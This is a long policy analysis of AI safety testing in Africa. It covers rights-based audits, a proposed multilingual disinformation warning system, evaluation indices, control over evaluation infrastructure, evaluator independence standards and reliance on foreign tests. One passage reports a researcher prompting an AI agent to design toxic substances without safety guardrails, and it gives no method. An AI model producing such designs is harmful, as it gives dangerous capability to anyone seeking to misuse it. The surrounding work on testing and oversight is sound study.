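Segun and colleagues conclude that African policy on AI safety should start from human rights, especially the rights of the people most exposed to harm. Governments would have a duty to protect people from discrimination, surveillance and limits on free expression. Affected communities would help decide how institutions design and use AI, and people harmed by a system would be able to hold someone to account. Morocco's National Human Rights Council has promoted a similar approach called "human rights by design".

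Auditors can base tests on rights. For the right to equal treatment, an auditor would check whether people in similar circumstances get different decisions. For privacy, the auditor would check what data the system collects and who can see them. For the right to a remedy, the auditor could count the days from a person's complaint to an explanation or a corrected decision. Segun and colleagues do not work out such measures. A list of rights also doesn't include a pass mark, so an evaluator would still have to decide, for example, how large a difference in approval rates is acceptable.

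*Preliminary Report* cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities, which researchers used to develop a practical method for assessing the effect of AI on human rights. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws, so many of these countries could start to build their own record of decisions.

The approach is harder to apply when the government itself may be causing the harm. The government would have to protect citizens from systems its own police bought, and outsiders may not know those systems exist. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People* reports credible evidence of government misuse of AI in 35 of 135 countries. Only 18% of the countries require governments to disclose the algorithmic systems they use.

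### A warning system for at least 25 languages

Segun and colleagues also propose a system that would warn of deepfakes and coordinated disinformation across the continent. Software would monitor social media, messaging services and radio in real time. Language models would flag inflammatory stories in languages that platforms monitor poorly, such as Kiswahili and Oromo, and image-recognition software would check for faked pictures and videos. People with local knowledge would help interpret the results. Journalists, peacebuilders and authorities would then receive warnings early enough to respond.

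The proposal includes benchmarks for at least 25 African languages, whose immediate purpose would be to check whether the warning system is accurate and fair in each one. They would not necessarily show whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Oromo, but the open datasets that Segun and colleagues want the project to produce could help with such tests.

False alarms would be a serious practical problem. Suppose one message in 1,000 incites violence, and the software catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would flag about 20,900, and only 900 of them would be real incitement. Reviewers would have to sort through the flagged messages in 25 languages while the real incitement spread.

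The system could also be used for the surveillance that the same paper warns about, because software that finds calls for violence in private messages can also find calls for a strike. Segun and colleagues want authorities to receive the warnings, but they do not explain who would stop a government from using the system against its opponents. Limiting it to public posts and broadcasts would reduce this danger, but it would miss rumours that spread in private groups.

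The system seems to exist only as a proposal. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) mentions neither the warning system nor the 25-language benchmarks in its AI safety chapter, which describes smaller projects. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Center co-leads, is meeting community organisations to compile registers of AI harms to women and girls. The Center also helped found the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, whose 15 member organisations plan community-led assessments. Testers could eventually use a register to decide what to look for, but it cannot provide warnings while a rumour is spreading.

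### What the Global Index counts

Much of the case for action relies on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the Center publishes. In its first edition (2024), 11 of 41 African countries showed some activity between November 2021 and November 2023, which is the 26.8% that Segun and colleagues reported.

Researchers counted a country among the 11 if they found evidence of any one of three things: a government framework, a government action or an initiative by another organisation. A country could therefore qualify with only a policy document or a charity's project, without ever having tested a model. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three, and part of that evidence was a passage in its digital masterplan about the need for a future AI strategy.

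The second edition came out in July 2026 and covers November 2023 to September 2025, but it has no direct replacement for the figure of 11 out of 41. The closest equivalent is in Nairametrics' *Nigeria tops Africa in Global Responsible AI Index, ranks 38th worldwide* (2026), which names five African countries that introduced new frameworks for AI safety and security between the editions: Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Libya, Morocco and Nigeria. These five can't be added to the earlier 11, because Segun and colleagues had already counted Morocco and because they counted any sign of activity, not only new frameworks.

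The second edition does give a better idea of how much African rules can achieve. The 39 African countries it covers score 22 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 worldwide. Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) reports that almost 80% of the African indicators have no framework. Of the frameworks that exist, 21% are legally enforceable, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. About two-thirds (66%) of the African frameworks on labour and skills are in operation, but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability are.

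The second edition also found that safety and security is one of the fastest-growing areas of AI governance worldwide, though much of the growth concerns technical safeguards. This is what Orembo would predict. However, the index is not an independent check on Segun and colleagues, because seven of them work at the Center. It also measures what governments and civil society do about AI, so it does not show whether people in high-scoring countries suffer less harm.

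### Field trials, audits and complaints

Tests of a system's effect on people take longer than tests of its output, and their results may hold only for one place.

| Method | What testers measure | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model's answers or actions on set tasks | What people and institutions do with them |
| Field trial | How people fare with the system and without it | Rare harms, and conditions unlike those of the trial |
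| Audit of decisions | Refusals, errors and corrections in different groups | Systems that their owners keep secret |
| Complaint data | Harm that people report | Harm that people do not notice or cannot report |

*Preliminary Report* describes a trial in Türkiye in which researchers gave nearly a thousand secondary school pupils different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, and those with a tutor that gave hints and guided their reasoning did 127% better. In a later assessment, however, the pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. The field trial showed that pupils learned less when they let the chatbot solve the problems, which a capability test would have missed because it would have measured only how well the chatbot solved them.

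Audits need records that companies rarely hand over willingly, so auditors depend more on the law than on computing power. Nairametrics notes that Nigeria's Data Protection Act prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing. An auditor could check whether loan officers ever overrule the software. If they approve its decision every time, the human review is only a formality. Audits also require information about income, sex or ethnicity that a lender may not collect, and collecting it creates a privacy risk.

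Complaints are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The rise could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more diligent reporting. A low number can also mislead, because someone who does not know that software refused them a loan will not report an AI incident. In a survey of 3,095 South Africans described in the Center's annual report, about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. Orembo therefore wants civil society organisations to take part in testing, since they often hear of harm long before it reaches a formal complaints system. They could ask people about refused loans or confusing prescriptions and then trace the software involved.

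### Harm that testers find too late

People who worry most about severe harm can reply that these methods find a problem only after it has hurt someone. At a September 2025 webinar on the paper by Segun and colleagues, Darlington Akogo of the health technology company minoHealth AI argued for acting earlier. Akogo had prompted an AI agent called Moremi Bio to design toxic substances without safety guardrails, and concluded that such models have significant potential for misuse. In Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, Akogo warns that the technology is developing so fast that anyone who waits for misuse that severe may lose the chance to respond.

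The objection is decisive for biological attacks, since testers should not wait for one to happen. It has less force against field trials, which can begin in one clinic with a human interpreter standing by. Learning from experience is often reasonable for refused loans, because the harm recurs and a lender can partly undo it. An audit of the first thousand decisions can then protect later applicants. Testers can rely more on evidence from use when the harm is reversible and a small trial would reveal it.

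Models tested before release still need checks afterwards. A lender can change its approval threshold, or a clinic can lose its interpreter, long after the tests. A slow harm can also become a large one if nobody tracks it. At the same webinar, Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa described AI safety without justice as "just safety for some", but agreed with Akogo that the danger was too serious to neglect.

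Segun and colleagues want a single continental institute to test locally developed models, study large-scale risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Orembo makes a similar proposal. Some of the staff could work on both everyday harms and large-scale risks. A clinician who speaks Kinyarwanda, for example, can judge whether a model mistranslates a prescription and whether it gives dangerous advice during an outbreak.

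Testing for dangerous capabilities and auditing everyday decisions still require different relationships with companies and governments. Testers need developers to grant them access and may have to keep their findings secret. Auditors need legal access to lenders and ministries, and should normally publish their findings so that people can seek redress. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill may hesitate to embarrass them. An institute that depends on a government would be badly placed to audit that government's police cameras, so that work should go to a body with its own legal powers and budget, such as an independent human rights commission.

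## The view that control over testing matters more than taking part in it

An institute can know what it wants to find out about a model and still depend on others for the model, the computers and the money. Adan and colleagues argued in November 2026 that this dependence exists throughout AI evaluation in Africa. African researchers translate test items, mark answers, supply medical images and write new tasks. They less often decide what a test should measure, and they rarely control the computers and models used in it.

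Adan and colleagues argue that Africa has a control gap as well as the more familiar shortage of resources. They accept that the shortage is real, and the United Nations Development Programme has estimated that only 5% of the continent's AI specialists have the computing power they need. But they argue that donations can fail to narrow the control gap. A company that gives researchers free use of its model still chooses the terms and can end the arrangement.

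### Power, access, adequacy and independence

Analysts use the PAAI framework, named after its four dimensions, to examine evaluation infrastructure. This includes the computing power, model access, test data and software that a test needs, and the funding and agreements that keep them available.

Power over testing has two parts. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access a test needs. A team can have some design authority without setting the rules. For example, the Kenyan researchers chose the content of the phishing tasks they wrote, but Singapore's institute wrote the annotation guide and led the analysis.

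Access covers the terms on which evaluators use the infrastructure, including who may apply, how long access lasts, whether evaluators can renew it, and whether they run the model themselves or only receive its answers. Restrictions on publication matter too, but none of the commercial programmes that the African projects used discloses its publication rules.

A test is adequate if it is technically good enough for its purpose and suits the place it is supposed to describe. A large, carefully scored benchmark can still contain the wrong questions. Kenyan researchers criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, because it relied on expert opinion over stronger evidence and overlooked tropical diseases.

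Independence means that evaluators can choose what to test, use their own judgement and publish what they find without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider. Adan and colleagues add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep testing as new models come out. A company can weaken independence without censoring anyone. Meredith Whittaker argued in 2021 that researchers who rely on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might lose them access later.

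### Four arrangements of control

Since a team can hold either kind of authority without the other, there are four possible arrangements.

In **extractive collaboration**, the African participants have neither kind of control, or at most a share in the design. Researchers in Barcelona wanted to know whether a model that reads fetal ultrasound scans would work in African hospitals. Hospitals in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda collected scans from 120 patients in total. The Barcelona team trained the model on Spanish data, adapted it with a few local cases and did all the analysis in Spain. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors and were credited with collecting images.

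The adapted model was highly accurate on the African scans, so the study may well have been useful. The complaint is that it left the hospitals no better able to test the next model. More computing power would not have changed this, because the whole study ran on one ordinary graphics card. The hospitals lacked expertise, institutional capacity and a say in the study's design.

In **dependent innovation**, African researchers design the evaluation but do not control the systems it runs on. Masakhane, a community of researchers who work on African languages, created Uhura by translating two English benchmarks into six African languages. The team then tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI. The team had only black-box access, which either company could have cut off. Several team members also worked for OpenAI.

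In **constrained independence**, African researchers lead the design and control at least part of the infrastructure, but lack the resources to do more. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The team chose the question, prepared the data, trained and tested the models, and released them openly. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for about 20 hours on high-end graphics processors but gave the foundation no say in the design.

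In **execution without design**, the reverse of dependent innovation, an organisation runs tests that others have designed. None of the African projects worked this way. The EU's AI Office did when it ran cybersecurity tests in the July 2025 joint exercise, so a lack of design authority is not always a sign of poverty.

Each arrangement needs a different remedy. A larger grant would help Sunbird directly. The ultrasound hospitals would need a role in designing the study, and Uhura would need access that a company could not withdraw.

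### Who controlled the twelve projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and public code repositories for African evaluation projects carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found over 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and included 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions, users or settings, and have enough public documentation for at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

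The twelve projects also include AfroBench and IrokoBench, two Masakhane-led benchmarks for African languages. Another is InkubaLM, a small language model that the South African company Lelapa AI built and tested. For SAfriSenti, two South African universities collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, and volunteers helped label them by sentiment. Georgia Tech and Google Research looked for cultural bias in medical models, using published accounts of herbal remedies from ten African countries.

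| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence of African participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extractive collaboration** | | | |
| Multilingual joint exercise | External | External | None |
| Agentic joint exercise (Kenya's part) | Partial | External | Minimal |
| Georgia Tech medical study | External | External | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound study | External | External | Not assessed |
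| **Dependent innovation** | | | |
| Uhura | African | External | Partial |
| AfroBench | African | External | Partial |
| IrokoBench | African | External | Partial |
| Kenyan critique of HealthBench | African | None used | Of the critique only |
| Rwandan review of AI in universities | African | None used | Of the analysis only |
| **Constrained independence** | | | |
| InkubaLM | African | Partial | Partial |
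| Sunbird AI | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti | African | African | High |

African teams led the design of eight projects but fully controlled the infrastructure of only two, Sunbird and SAfriSenti. Only those two projects reached high independence. Teams with design authority alone reached partial independence at most.

SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding. Its researchers used university computers, paid for some extra cloud computing and relied on volunteers who spoke the languages. Highly independent work can therefore be cheap, at least on this scale.

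However, neither team needed a frontier company's cooperation. Sunbird tested speech models it had trained itself, and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing multilingual models. Their success is encouraging for anyone who wants to evaluate small or open models, but it offers little guidance on how an African institute could test a closed frontier model under conditions the institute sets.

### A finding partly built into the definitions

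Adan and colleagues concede that their definitions account for part of the link between infrastructure and independence, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But they say the cases also show that design authority alone never raised a team above partial independence.

However, their coding rules already guarantee that result. A team's independence counts as partial if it controls design and publication but depends on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw, and as high only if it also controls execution. A team on borrowed infrastructure could not have scored high even if it had published a highly critical report on its sponsor's model.

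Only two of the eight African-designed projects ran on infrastructure that Africans controlled. This is the more informative result because the definitions did not determine it in advance. It shows that teams were exposed to pressure, but not that any gave in to it. Stronger evidence would be a team that dropped a model from its tests or softened a finding to protect its credits. The study reports no such case, and describes Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as published independently.

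The sample is also smaller than it looks. Two of the twelve projects ran no models, and no African author had a role in design or analysis in the Georgia Tech and Barcelona studies. The Georgia Tech paper had no authors from African institutions and took its material from published literature, so it is hard to call a collaboration. That leaves eight evaluations, two of which involve the same Kenyan institute.

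All the evidence comes from public documents. Adan and colleagues spoke informally with people from several projects to check their reading of these documents, but did not use the conversations as data. They call a role "not documented" when no report mentions it, and the reports may describe the leading institutes' work more fully than their partners'. Kenya may have run models without anyone recording it, or chosen to concentrate on other tasks. Canada, a much richer country, has no recorded model runs in the joint exercises either. The search would also have missed unpublished tests by banks, telecom companies or ministries.

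The coders' treatment of free company credits is hard to follow. Under the published rule, such credits count as partial infrastructure authority. The coders gave that rating to Lelapa AI, which used Microsoft credits, but marked infrastructure as external for Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which also relied on credits. The difference may be justified, since Lelapa used its credits to train and test its own model, whereas the Uhura team needed access to models that belonged to the companies. However, the rule makes no such distinction. If the coders had applied it literally, all three benchmarks would have moved to constrained independence, which is still only partial, and only the two projects that ran no models would have remained under dependent innovation.

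One of the coders' institutions also had a connection to a project being rated. Two of the paper's seven authors, Nourhan Abdelrhim and Benjamin Rosman, work at the University of the Witwatersrand, one of the two universities behind SAfriSenti. SAfriSenti's high rating follows from the published criteria, so there is no particular reason to doubt it, but coders from other institutions would have been a useful check.

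### The AEF-1 standard

For comparison, Adan and colleagues used AEF-1, a December 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for outside evaluations of companies' AI systems. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the forum as an industry group.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation. Evaluators need enough technical access to make at least open-ended queries and ideally to see the model's internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results, and be open about their methods. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, quotes two further conditions, that the company must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances and that the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts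 of interest.

None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all the conditions, but the reasons differ:

- **The joint exercises.** Kenya had no independent access to the models in either exercise and worked under rules that others had set. In the multilingual exercise, it also lacked freedom of analysis.
- **Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench.** The teams depended on credits and grants that expire, and their papers do not establish lasting access.
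- **InkubaLM.** Lelapa AI depended on computing power that Microsoft could withdraw.
- **Sunbird and SAfriSenti.** These came closest. They were short of money or paid staff, and no company stood in their way.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the three benchmarks. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that temporary access can be enough for one evaluation, and AEF-1 deals with evaluations one at a time. Whether a team can test next year's model is important, but the question belongs more to Adan and colleagues' framework than to AEF-1.

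According to Bak-Coleman, the AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether any evaluation staff also work for the company whose system they are testing. Uhura tested OpenAI models and had OpenAI employees among its authors. This does not make the results wrong, but a reader would want to know it at least as much as the expiry date of the credits.

The twelve projects were all under way or finished by the month AEF-1 appeared, so they were hardly designed to comply with it. Adan and colleagues also object that most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the necessary infrastructure. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that helped write AEF-1, assesses frontier models before their release, which none of the twelve African projects is known to have done. A standard for people who already have access is of limited help to those still trying to get it, which is the problem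 PAAI addresses.

### How independent evaluators are elsewhere

Very few evaluators anywhere would satisfy all these demands. Adan and colleagues make the same point about academic research, and the best-connected evaluators of frontier models also work within limits the companies set.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is among the most prominent of these evaluators. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave it about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview employees so it could estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended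 on it.

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, but AI companies supply the model access and usage credits it needs. Under the rules that Adan and colleagues applied to the African projects, METR would probably rate as partially independent, like Uhura. METR saw far more than the Uhura team did, but it still depended on a company's willingness to give it access.

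Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 does not deal with the pressure on evaluators to go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. The checklist also covers only current employment, so METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about working for both, even though one of its evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the assessment. Bak-Coleman was able to criticise the talks because METR had disclosed them.

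Laws seldom require anything stricter. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, including some in Kenyan and Nigerian bills. Ninety involve self-assessment by the organisation responsible, while only thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party. Independent checks mostly come from financial supervision and data protection. These are promising routes for an African regulator to examine a bank's loan software, but they do not by themselves give it access to a frontier developer's models.

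In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators inside AI companies have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Robert Trager, who signed the letter, also co-wrote the paper on African evaluation. Prominent American and British evaluators still have to ask for these conditions, so their absence in Nairobi is not a specifically African failure.

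Adan and colleagues would largely agree, since they found a similar division of authority among the mostly rich members of the joint exercises. But the comparison weakens the case for full independence as a goal for a new institute with a small budget. Such an institute would do better to work out which kinds of dependence matter for a particular test. A team checking an open model's medical advice in Kinyarwanda can download the model without its developer's help, whereas a team that wants to examine an unreleased model has to negotiate access with the developer, wherever the team is based.

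### Whether taking part leads to control

A defender of joint testing could argue that evaluators earn authority by taking part. Kenya's institute marked answers and wrote up the Kiswahili results in one exercise, and within months was designing fraud tasks for the next. METR ran pilot risk assessments with several AI companies before Anthropic opened its internal data. Developers and leading institutes have good reasons to share sensitive models first with people whose work they know. A small institute can also learn a lot from a test it could not have run alone.

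Kenya's role grew, but without any documented control over the infrastructure. Two exercises are too few to show whether control would have followed. METR's example is only partly reassuring, because it gained much better access but not control over what it could publish. Adan and colleagues do not oppose collaboration, but they think partners should use it to build capacity that remains when the exercise ends.

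People who hold this view propose conditions that would show whether participants have control over testing. Each participant should lead the work on at least one type of harm, including how to score it. Participants should receive models and computing power directly, under written terms that last several years. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using the data and tools they helped create. As far as the public record shows, Kenya's role in the July 2025 exercise met none of these conditions in full.

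Some of them would cost little. The Kenyan team could repeat its test whenever a new mid-size open model came out if it had a few Kiswahili-speaking annotators, permission to reuse the ten fraud tasks and their tools, and one of the machines for such models that Ireri and colleagues priced at under $10,000.

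## The view that adoption should come first and foreign tests can be relied on

Supporters of putting adoption first would have the people who could run such tests install AI tools in clinics or train teachers to use them instead, because delay does harm and because foreign institutes already test the same models well enough. Many African politicians and companies openly give the first reason, but it is much harder to find anyone who gives the second.

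### What politicians and companies have said

In July 2026 South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, told Google's first cloud summit in Africa that everyone should take up "AI-enabled services at scale". According to The Citizen's *Africa must seize AI now or be left behind*, he warned that countries that hesitated would fall behind. In the prepared text of the speech, *Google Cloud Summit*, he also promised rules to ensure that companies develop and deploy AI responsibly.

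Lacina Koné heads Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, quote his warning that failing to invest in AI would mean "a definite economic setback". In the same sentence, he also warns of growing dependence on the United States and China. In *The old Africa does not exist anymore*, an interview with the German development agency GIZ, Koné calls reliance on a few outsiders for critical digital infrastructure a risk that no serious country can ignore. He is therefore unlikely to support leaving the testing to foreigners, even though he strongly advocates investment in AI.

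Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs the communications committee in South Africa's parliament, makes the most direct argument about delay. The country's move to digital television has dragged on under nine ministers. The state has installed about 1.3 million of the 1.8 million decoders that households need, and it still pays to run the analogue system. Business Day's *No more set-top box sagas* (2026) reports that Sangoni-Diko blamed "regulatory uncertainty" and said the country could not wait for perfect rules. Sangoni-Diko still wants guardrails, however, and the example concerns unclear rules. A quick, predictable test might help to avoid that uncertainty.

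Kenya offers a more encouraging precedent. Bitange Ndemo, a former senior official in its technology ministry, recalls that the government let the first Seacom undersea cable land without knowing whether people would use it. It then removed duties on computers for university students and paid attention to training. In *Learn from the past in implementing AI solutions* (Gibson, 2026), Ndemo credits this early adoption for Kenya's later success in mobile services. But adopting a clinical model early is riskier, because a faulty model does more harm the more people use it, while an unused cable mainly wastes money.

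The telecom group Vodacom and the law firm Bowmans want governments to phase in regulation as their institutions grow. Their paper, summarised in IT-Online's *AI governance in Africa must reflect the continent’s realities* (2026), also recommends rules suited to local languages, infrastructure and digital skills. Capital FM's *Kabogo calls for responsible AI governance to unlock Africa’s digital economy* (2026) reports that Kenya's technology minister, William Kabogo, expects AI to create millions of jobs but wants governments to build safety and accountability frameworks at the same time.

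None of these people proposes relying on foreign tests instead of African ones, so that part of the case needs a separate argument.

### Where governments put their money

Budgets show the priority on growth more clearly than speeches do. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Onunwa and Shehu, 2025) reviews the policies of twenty countries as of October 2025, four of which are shown in the table.

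| Country | Money and activity | Rules and oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | About $1.1 billion by 2030, mainly for infrastructure | An AI bill in draft; ethical principles without binding rules |
| Ethiopia | $7.7 million in a year for its AI institute, which develops tools such as cancer detection | A data protection law but no AI law |
| Egypt | 1,300 new AI trainees; projects with IBM and Huawei; no clear budget lines | A centre for responsible AI and a promised regulatory framework |
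| Mauritius | 25 million rupees for AI in the public sector; tax relief for small firms that invest in AI | Binding AI rules only for automated financial advice |

Onunwa and Shehu list no separate sum for testing in any of the four. Their scoring has a similar bias. It gives points for foreign AI investment, but none of its twelve criteria covers whether a country can test a model. Egypt and Ethiopia share the top score of 20 out of 24, although neither has a binding AI law.

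The pattern continued in 2026. Capital FM reported in October that governments were concentrating on economic growth, investment and competitiveness in their new frameworks. In November, Nigeria's digital economy minister, Bosun Tijani, named five foundations for AI: connectivity, computing infrastructure, data, skills and research, and "lastly, policy and institutions". The order may mean little, but he did not include testing. Vanguard's *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (2026) also reports that Nigeria is putting $2 billion into 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

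South Africa is rewriting the draft policy it withdrew in April. iAfrica reports that Benjamin Rosman, who co-wrote the paper about control over testing with Adan, chairs the expert panel. The new draft was due to go to Cabinet in November, with public consultation to follow in January 2027.

Remy Takang, a Cameroonian lawyer who advises on AI assurance, would put basic infrastructure before AI strategies. In Biometric Update's *Africa’s AI ambitions depend on stronger digital public infrastructure, expert says*, he argues that AI will fail without dependable electricity, internet connections and digital identity systems. This is a problem for supporters of adoption first, because their argument about scarce money also applies to adopting AI. A ministry that cannot afford to test a clinical model may also lack the electricity to run it.

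### The cost of waiting

Large forecasts of AI's economic benefits don't show what a country would lose by testing a particular tool for a few months. Vodacom and Bowmans say AI could add $1.5 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030 if the continent captures a tenth of the global market. Wiaterek and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.9 trillion by the same year, with no such condition.

Suppose a clinical AI assistant has a 90% chance of working properly and preventing 100 deaths in its first year, and a 10% chance of having a hidden fault that causes 300 deaths before anyone notices. If a government introduces it immediately, it prevents 60 deaths on average (90 minus 30). If the government spends the whole year testing it instead, it prevents none, so waiting results in 60 more deaths on average that year.

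A one-month test that reliably caught the fault would do better than either. The government would lose a month of benefit but avoid the faulty tool, preventing more than 80 deaths on average. With these numbers, testing first is worthwhile if it takes less than four months. The numbers are invented, but they show why people who favor adopting first have a good case against slow tests and a weak one against quick tests. A government can also introduce the tool in a few clinics while the test runs.

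The case is stronger still once a foreign institute has published a sound evaluation, because other countries can use it for free and would learn little by repeating it on the same model in the same language. Few African institutes could improve on British tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, because these tests require rare expertise. Ireri and colleagues themselves conclude that misalignment has no distinctively African form, which also suggests that some foreign results will hold everywhere.

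### How medicines regulators rely on one another

Medicines agencies call this reliance. A regulator gives significant weight to another body's assessment in its own decision but remains responsible for the outcome. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026) describes three main types. Agencies can share the work, carry out a shortened review based on another agency's assessment, or accept that agency's decision with little or no further review.

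Lenacapavir, an injection that protects people from HIV for six months, shows how this works. The European Medicines Agency assessed it under a procedure for medicines intended for use outside the European Union. Experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) and eight national regulators, six of them African, contributed. Countries could then obtain the technical assessments and inspection reports under confidentiality agreements. Zambia approved the drug in November 2025 after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe took 18, according to allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time* (2025).

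South Africa's regulator worked alongside the European agency and took about eight months from application to approval for lenacapavir, an HIV prevention injection. allAfrica's *Breakthrough HIV Prevention Jab Given Green Light in SA* puts the usual time at well over a year. Eswatini relies more on foreign reviews and authorises imports based on approvals by South Africa and the WHO, as AVAC's *Lenacapavir Regulatory Approval* (2026) notes. A small country can therefore rely on a neighbour with more specialists instead of doing everything itself or trusting Europe.

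WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises national regulators that rely on other agencies' assessments to concentrate on work those agencies cannot do for them, such as watching for side effects and checking products on the local market. The equivalent for AI would be to use foreign tests for dangerous capabilities and spend local money on finding out what happens when AI is used in clinics, banks and schools.

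### Whether AI tests meet the same conditions

A country can rely on a foreign test only if it is using the same product that was tested. Brazil's shortened review, for example, is open only to devices essentially identical to the ones a foreign regulator approved. An open model can meet this condition because an African team can download the exact file that a foreign institute tested. With a closed model, the team usually has to trust the company about which version it is using. A business may also add its own instructions, documents or software tools to a model, so a hospital's assistant may behave quite differently from the model it is built on.

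Whether a foreign test can be relied on also depends on the intended use. Singapore's health regulator offers a shortened review only if a device's intended use is essentially the same as the one the foreign regulator approved. A British test of whether a model helps hackers is relevant in Lagos, because the model could help hackers there too, but it is not evidence that the model can explain a prescription in Hausa. How often such differences matter has to be measured, and may vary by language and task.

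The IMDRF guide gives the example of a regulator that wants to rely on a foreign agency but discovers that the agency exempts low-risk devices from registration, so it excludes those devices from the arrangement. An African government should be equally careful with AI. If foreign institutes have not examined loan software or medical translation, there is no assessment to rely on, however good their other work may be.

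Access to evidence is another difficulty. The regulators that approved lenacapavir could see confidential reports, whereas the public often sees only part of an AI evaluation, as with METR's study of Anthropic. Confidentiality agreements between institutes could help, but the IMDRF guide notes that regulators may need a manufacturer's permission to share sensitive information. AI institutes would probably face the same problem with developers.

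Zambia used the European agency's scientific opinion on lenacapavir to decide whether to license the drug. Most AI safety institutes, however, publish test results without declaring a model fit for use, and African governments generally do not require approval for a general-purpose model. For now, relying on foreign tests would therefore be most useful where a government already has a decision to make, for instance when a health ministry is choosing a clinical assistant.

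Some medical AI may fit the existing system. The IMDRF's definition of a medical device includes software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. An African regulator could therefore use a foreign assessment of an AI tool that reads X-rays, if national law allows reliance for devices. The regulator would have more trouble with a general chatbot that nurses consult, because the maker may not have intended it for diagnosis.

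### Enough skill to judge someone else's test

A country that relies on foreign tests still needs people who can read the reports and notice what they leave out. Zimbabwe relied partly on foreign reviews to approve HIV prevention products quickly. According to aidsmap's *Zimbabwe shows how to make new HIV prevention products available quickly*, it also took part in a project with other southern African agencies to strengthen regulation and the monitoring of side effects. The assessors from Zambia and Zimbabwe who worked on lenacapavir could question the European evidence before their own agencies used it.

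According to Onunwa and Shehu, few African countries have regulators with the technical capacity to audit algorithms. Relying on foreign tests can reduce the number of testers a country needs, perhaps to a small team that checks foreign reports and repeats a few important tests. A government that spends everything on adoption will not have even that team, so it cannot sensibly rely on foreign tests.

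Wiaterek and colleagues add that foreign institutes share some important risk information only with those who take part in their meetings. They give no example of such information, and they overlook Kenya when they describe Africa as excluded from the international network of institutes. They also fear that competition may lead the countries that build advanced AI to neglect safeguards. That risk is a good reason to check from time to time whether a foreign institute still deserves trust, which again requires people who know how to test AI.

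Some politicians who want more AI are also wary of dependence on foreign technology. Mondli Gungubele, South Africa's deputy communications minister, said in November 2026 that "adoption is not the same as ownership", according to ITWeb's *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty* (2026). The Citizen's *Africa told to invest in AI to drive economic transformation* reports that Tanzania's education minister, Adolf Mkenda, told a conference in Dar es Salaam that Africa should not rely entirely on technology from elsewhere. Both were talking about who builds and profits from AI, so their remarks support local testing only indirectly.

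Ramaphosa's emphasis had changed by September 2026. In *Statement during session on Shaping the Future for Inclusive Global Growth*, he told the BRICS summit in New Delhi that AI companies should face external checks and audits, as drug makers and airlines do. He also wanted an international body to evaluate AI and "simultaneous investment in sovereign AI capacity" for developing economies, as Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reported. He had already called for sovereign capacity in July, but the demand for outside checks on developers was new. "Sovereign AI capacity" could also cover data centres and home-grown models, and the phrase does not commit anyone to paying for testers.

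### Evidence that would favour adoption first

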